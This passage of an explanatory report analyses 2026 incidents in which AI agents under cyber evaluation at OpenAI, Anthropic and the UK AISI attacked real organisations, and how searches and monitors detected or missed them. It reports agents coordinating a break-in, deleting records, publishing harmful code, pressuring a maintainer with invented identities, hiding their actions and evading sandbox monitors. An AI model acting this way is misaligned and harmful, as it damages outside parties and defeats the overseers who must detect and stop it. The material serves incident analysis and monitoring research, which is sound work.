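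The known-harm grades rest mainly on financial loss. Two companies investigating a break-in and rebuilding servers would almost certainly spend more than $10,000, which is enough for level 2. Level 3 starts at $1 million. OpenAI says that delaying its research was costly but gives no figure, and assessors could disagree about whether to count the cost of a precaution as harm. The worst-case grades are rougher estimates. The level 4 grade for 5 July assumes that agents able to find a new flaw in widely used software could have caused more than $100 million in damage elsewhere.

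A rule that waited for level 2 harm would not have prompted action until 20 July. The loss-of-control trigger would have prompted it by 5 July, six days before the first theft from Hugging Face. Whether it would have done so on 27 June depends on how people define control. OpenAI could still have ended the run at any time, so a strict assessor might say that it had not lost control. Another might reply that a company lacks control over agents that are doing things it has forbidden and doesn't fully know about.

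The trigger would also have needed to cover the restart. OpenAI interrupted the evaluations on 5 July, but the break-in followed because it resumed them two days later, after repairing the server but without explaining why the agents had attacked it. A useful rule would have required that explanation before anyone ran the test again.

The evidence of 27 June is easier to grade now that we know what happened in July. A fair test would also count the occasions when agents sent unexpected messages and nothing followed. OpenAI's later review of one training run suggests that this could matter a great deal. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during the run, while serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. An alarm for any unexpected message would therefore have sounded throughout. It would have been more informative to set an alarm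 only for the serious cases, but someone would have had to recognise beforehand how they differed from the rest.

### Limited damage or a warning about lost control

People disagreed about the severity of the break-in almost as soon as OpenAI disclosed it. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, called the disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people were ready to acknowledge the implications, and reported that safety experts thought OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity.

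The known damage supports a fairly low grade. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or products, and Hugging Face found no tampering with public models. Forlini quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Every destructive command it sent to Hugging Face's cloud systems was a simulation that changed nothing.

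That last point covers only one kind of command. The agents did alter a private code repository, though they withdrew the change before it reached any product. They also copied some private data to public parts of the site. A few agents took destructive action against other agents' work, apparently to stop the transfer of private data. Hugging Face was lucky that the agents weren't trying to sabotage the models that other companies download, since the same access would then have been far more dangerous.

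OpenAI also found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems in this kind of test when it gave them the instructions and software that its products use. If that result is right, the incident is less informative about ChatGPT than about what companies do with unreleased models. However, OpenAI designed the evaluation after the incident, and developers run their most capable models with the fewest protections during internal tests.

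OpenAI took the graver view. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) on 24 July that the incident marked "an important moment for AI safety". The August summary went further, saying that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the attack unprecedented in a post quoted by ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

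Both companies had something to gain from that description. It makes OpenAI's models sound powerful, and Delangue was asking OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build defences. Hutchins's complaint about OpenAI's motives is therefore reasonable, but the logs at Hugging Face and the transcripts that METR and Redwood read still show a coordinated break-in that no person had ordered.

Much of the disagreement disappears if people grade realised and potential harm separately. On Apollo Research's scale, the event would probably count as a "deviation", the mildest degree of lost control, because OpenAI could switch the agents off once it decided to. But during the attack OpenAI didn't know there was anything to switch off, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems. It was an incident that did moderate harm to Hugging Face, and also a near miss for something much worse.

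Some agents declined to take part. One judged the activity on the message board "clearly unethical" and left. About 500 of the 1,200 agents that used the board never joined the attack, though most of them may have been busy cheating in other ways. A few refusals among hundreds of participants are weak evidence that the models' restraint would limit the next incident.

### Triggers that do not wait for harm

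In August, OpenAI said it was developing triggers based on the severity of a model's behaviour. The draft list includes:

- trying to get around a security boundary;
- coordinating with other agents, or across separate runs, without permission;
- getting past another organisation's security controls.

None of the behaviours on the list requires anyone to have suffered harm, and the agents had shown the first two by late May. This doesn't independently test the list, because OpenAI wrote it with this incident in mind. The level attached to each behaviour matters more, because an email alert about unauthorised coordination would have changed little on 27 June.

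OpenAI's revised response plan also covers who must join a response, who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it. Monitoring systems that read models' written reasoning now alert staff to dangerous behaviour, aiming to do so within 30 minutes of the activity surfacing. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default from 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

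The events of 19 July give a rough idea of the benefit. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, agents were reading the stored secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. If the alert had counted as severe, the 30-minute rule would have required a pause by 12:33, about two hours before agents were reading the secrets.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic for the next incident, because OpenAI used this one to improve the monitors' detection of the same kinds of behaviour, and agents that behave differently may be harder to catch.

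Several of these ideas had developed further by the end of November. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, introduced a procedure for investigating and disclosing cases, along with the six new reports. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process for raising safety issues inside the company, so staff who notice something odd, as the team did in May, should have a clearer place to report it.

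OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major training run of the kind that produced these agents. The same requirement, if extended to tests, would have addressed OpenAI's decision on 7 July to resume its evaluations without a full explanation of the agents' behaviour. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a monitoring system with four automated layers, followed by a human response.

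OpenAI published the clearest rule for acting before harm occurs on 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without internet access, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A working version of that rule would have stopped the agents on 26 May, without anyone having to judge how serious their behaviour was. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. On 19 July, it took more than five hours to give the order, so the faster shutdown will help only if responders also give the order sooner.

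## Searching old logs for missed escapes: how the count depends on the search

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026 prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. By the day after it started looking, it had found three incidents it hadn't known about. A fourth came to light in August, in records the first search had missed.

### What Anthropic searched, and in what order

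The dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and from a longer assessment that Anthropic published in September.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did | Incidents known |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Began reviewing records of its hacking tests and stopped all such tests | 0 |
| 24 July | Finished identifying the first incidents | 3 |
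| 27 July | Contacted the three victims and the firm that built the tests | 3 |
| 30 July | Published the results of reviewing 141,006 test runs | 3 |
| August | Found a set of transcripts it had missed, and a January incident among them | 4 |
| After that | Scanned about 481 million transcripts | 4 |
| 9 September | Published the longer assessment | 4 |

In each incident, a Claude model taking a hacking test attacked the systems of real organisations. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, so the models didn't have to break out of anything. The three incidents in the July report involved six runs, four of them against the same company, and the earliest dated from April.

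The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, so if Anthropic had waited for them to complain, it might never have heard from them. Hugging Face, by contrast, detected its own break-in. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, welcomed the review but was concerned that nobody seemed to have been monitoring the tests in real time.

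Anthropic relied on AI agents for the July search because it wanted to disclose quickly. The agents missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found the gap and improved its count while assembling records for METR, before METR's independent investigation had begun. By then, the January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, was about seven months old.

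The four incidents were already known when Anthropic scanned its transcripts, although The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, implies that the scan uncovered them. The scan found those four again and no others of similar or worse severity, which leaves open how many milder ones there were. It first searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed only those, so it never saw any incident that left none of these signs.

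The apparent rate of bad runs depends heavily on the denominator. Six runs in 141,006 is one in 23,500, while seven in 481 million is one in 69 million. The rate seems to fall almost 3,000-fold even though Anthropic had found one more bad run. The second rate is so low because the wide scan included many transcripts of work unrelated to hacking. A more useful denominator would be the number of hacking tests that actually had internet access, which is smaller than either.

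Anthropic also changed its view of which incident was most serious. In July it named the four runs against one company, because Claude Opus 4.7 had reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The September assessment adds that the model deleted records, but by then Anthropic was most concerned about another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic had moved from ranking incidents by the damage done to ranking them by what the behaviour showed about the model, which matters more for judging potential harm.

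### More escapes, or more looking?

On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed two more cases, including one in which a model broke into a real website. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, disclosed an incident in its own testing the same day. Constantin (2026), in *An AI agent faked identities to plant malware*, counted at least four such disclosures within a month. The Next Web also mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test.

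The events ran from January to late July, but a chart of their disclosures would look like a sudden outbreak. Anthropic's cases appeared together because Anthropic searched for them all at once.

Searching old logs more thoroughly can't explain every reported incident, since Hugging Face and AISI both detected theirs through security monitoring within days of the first activity. AISI also gives a reason to expect more incidents as models improve. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

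Newer models don't always behave worse. In a simulated test that Anthropic modelled on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, always after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

The summer's disclosures are good evidence that laboratories had been missing incidents, but weak evidence that incidents had become more common. To measure a change in frequency, a laboratory would need to apply the same search to every month's records and divide the number of incidents found each month by the number of runs with internet access that month. The count may still be incomplete. According to The Next Web, researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten undisclosed sites.

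### Why AISI's rate can't be compared with Anthropic's

AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

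Ten in 122 is 8.2%, about 1,900 times Anthropic's rate of six in 141,006. Most of that gap could come from differences in how the two organisations tested and counted:

- AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. Anthropic's figure covers runs in which the model could have obtained access, which is a much looser condition.
- AISI counted attempts, including failed ones. Anthropic counted only cases in which a model got into someone else's systems, and by that definition AISI's worst case would not count.
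- AISI combined automated scanning with expert reading of the records, which is feasible for 122 runs but not for 141,006.

The mix of models matters as well. AISI's report gives the number of runs for the two models involved, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of Mythos 5 runs that went wrong:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share |
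|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, its headline rate would probably have been about 21%. That figure covers only one difficult challenge, which in some runs was set up so that the agent wrongly believed there was no permitted solution.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and within an hour staff had stopped every run and isolated the relevant machines. AISI describes the incident as contained at that point, but strictly it wasn't, because staff needed hours and days more to review the other runs and establish who had been affected. The unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, so general security monitoring took up to three days to detect it. AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests and, according to its *Building a more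 secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), resumed most testing around the end of September, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access.

### What an empty search rules out

Suppose each run has the same probability p of producing an incident, and n independent runs produce none. The formula from the SARS example then gives the highest rate still compatible with the data:

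p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 10,000 clean runs, the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%.

This assumes that the search would notice every incident. If its detection sensitivity is s, a run produces a *detected* incident with probability p × s, so the limit applies to that product and

p_max ≈ 3/(ns).

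Small tests give loose upper limits. The five other models in AISI's challenge had a total of 44 clean runs, which gives an upper limit of about 7% if they all behave alike. If they don't, each model needs its own limit. An even split would give each model about nine runs, for which the exact formula gives a limit of 28%. The test therefore can't show that any one of these models is safer than Mythos 5, at 21%.

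A company searching old logs usually also wants to know how many incidents in them it has missed. If the logs contain M incidents and the search catches each with probability s, it misses all of them with probability (1 − s)^M, which does not depend on the size of the search. The last column below gives the largest M for which that probability is still above 5%.

| Detection sensitivity | Upper limit on the rate after 10,000 clean runs | Incidents an empty search could plausibly have missed |
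|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.033% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.06% | 4 |
| 10% | 0.3% | 28 |

The last column would be the same for a scan of 481 million transcripts, because a scan's value as evidence that nothing else happened depends entirely on its sensitivity.

Anthropic's scan found all four known incidents again. A scan that catches 47% of incidents would do this about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the result shows only that the scan probably catches more than 47%. At 47%, it could plausibly have missed another four. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the scan, which makes them an easy test.

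Sensitivity depends on coverage, meaning whether monitors operate everywhere they should, and on whether a monitor would recognise misbehaviour where it does operate. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) treats these as separate claims for outsiders to check. If a search covers 80% of the relevant records and recognises 90% of the incidents in them, its sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Anthropic's July search failed on coverage, so a better reader of transcripts would not have helped.

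Developers can estimate the second part by running the monitor on known cases. AISI did this for a monitor that looks for cheating, using examples people had identified by hand, and treats the monitor's counts as minimums.

### Estimating what two searches both missed

When a search's sensitivity is unknown, investigators can estimate it by running a second, independent search. This method, called capture–recapture, could have helped count the victims of the 2025 espionage campaign.

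1. Search A finds a incidents, search B finds b, and m of them appear on both lists.
2. B found m of A's a incidents, so B's sensitivity is about m/a.
3. B's total of b is therefore about m/a of all the incidents, which makes the total N = ab/m.
4. The searches found a + b − m different incidents between them. Subtracting this from N leaves (a − m)(b − m)/m that both missed.

Suppose two teams at the payroll company search separately for servers the agent reached. One finds 12, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. The teams have found 16 different servers, so they have missed about 4. If the lists had no server in common, the formula would divide by zero, but the lack of overlap would suggest that the company had found only a small part of the problem.

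For Anthropic, the formula's estimate of no missed incidents is unreliable because the two searches weren't independent. The July search found three incidents and the large scan found four, including the same three, so the estimated total is 3 × 4 ÷ 3, or 4. The same company designed both searches, used AI to read transcripts in both, and already had the first results when it planned the second.

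### Related incidents and hidden ones

The estimate is too low when the searches tend to miss the same incidents. Suppose there are 40 incidents, 20 obvious and 20 obscure, and each of two searches catches 90% of the obvious ones but only 10% of the obscure ones. Each search finds 20 incidents, and about 16 are on both lists. The formula then estimates a total of 25, with one incident missed by both searches, when both actually missed about 16, nearly all of them obscure.

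The 3/n rule also fails when runs aren't independent. Anthropic's four incidents all happened in tests from the same outside firm, Irregular. The four Opus 4.7 runs attacked the same company because it shared a name with the test's fictional target. In AISI's challenge, one agent left public messages and instructions for others, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

If the fault lies in the test environment, the number of environments matters more than the number of runs. Suppose a developer has 10,000 clean runs from 20 environments, and a misconfigured environment affects every run in it. The developer then has only 20 independent observations. The upper limit on the share of faulty environments is 14%, which is much less reassuring than an upper limit of 0.03% of runs.

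Concealment distorts the calculation more, because it makes sensitivity depend on what the agent does. When a member of the public challenged the harmful code in AISI's case, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Doctors tend to find the severe cases first in an epidemic, but investigators might find the most serious cases last when agents hide their actions. The average severity of the known incidents would then be lower than the true average.

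Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions in any of the four incidents. This is good news about those incidents, but it is weak evidence that no others were concealed. A transcript search mostly finds incidents that an agent left visible, so investigators would see the same result whether or not hidden ones existed.

### METR's doubts about the monitoring

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary on a security blog, points out that the previous rating was "very low". The commentary also notes that, in the report's section on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safety classifiers. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, so this was another failure of coverage.

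In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher. Based on examples left out of the public version, they thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

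A "low" risk rating, like a search that finds nothing, can be weak evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. The company's methods would produce a "low" rating 95% of the time if the risk is low and 70% of the time if it is high. After a "low" rating, the chance that the risk is high falls only to about 16%.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication, although it redacted nothing. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic later announced, on 15 October, that six METR staff were getting nearly the same internal access as its own risk team, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis. METR had more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which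 also concluded in November that catastrophic risks were low. But that review covers AI that speeds up AI research, so it doesn't settle the doubts about monitoring for misalignment.

### Models that are harder to monitor

Sensitivity measured on one model may not hold for the next. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) examined how AI systems could become harder to monitor and harder to investigate after an incident. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

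In one of AISI's experiments, models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Some of the other 55% may have been failed attempts, so the monitor caught at most 55% of successful escapes. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs.

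AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The result still shows that a sensitivity estimate from older models could be badly out of date.

In another experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Anthropic's investigators relied heavily on Claude's written reasoning to work out why it had attacked real companies. If models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, a search of old transcripts will reveal less about what a model intended.

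### Anthropic's position

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since its models had been told they had no internet access. It wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that the company later retreated from this position. By the end of August, Anthropic had described both a security failure and two alignment problems in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

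The September assessment explains the change. Anthropic had taken the models' statements that they were in a simulation as a sign of what they believed. Further tests suggested that the models, Mythos 5 in particular, had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Anthropic now considers the incidents serious and more severe than any of this kind it had reported before. It still argues that each model stayed within its assigned task, that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and that the safeguards on its released products would have added protection. It also now sets requirements for outside firms that test its unreleased models without safeguards.

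Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. But separate monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, which concerned Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic is trying to make these monitors harder to mislead. Until it succeeds, a clean result from them is least reliable for serious incidents like the Mythos 5 one.
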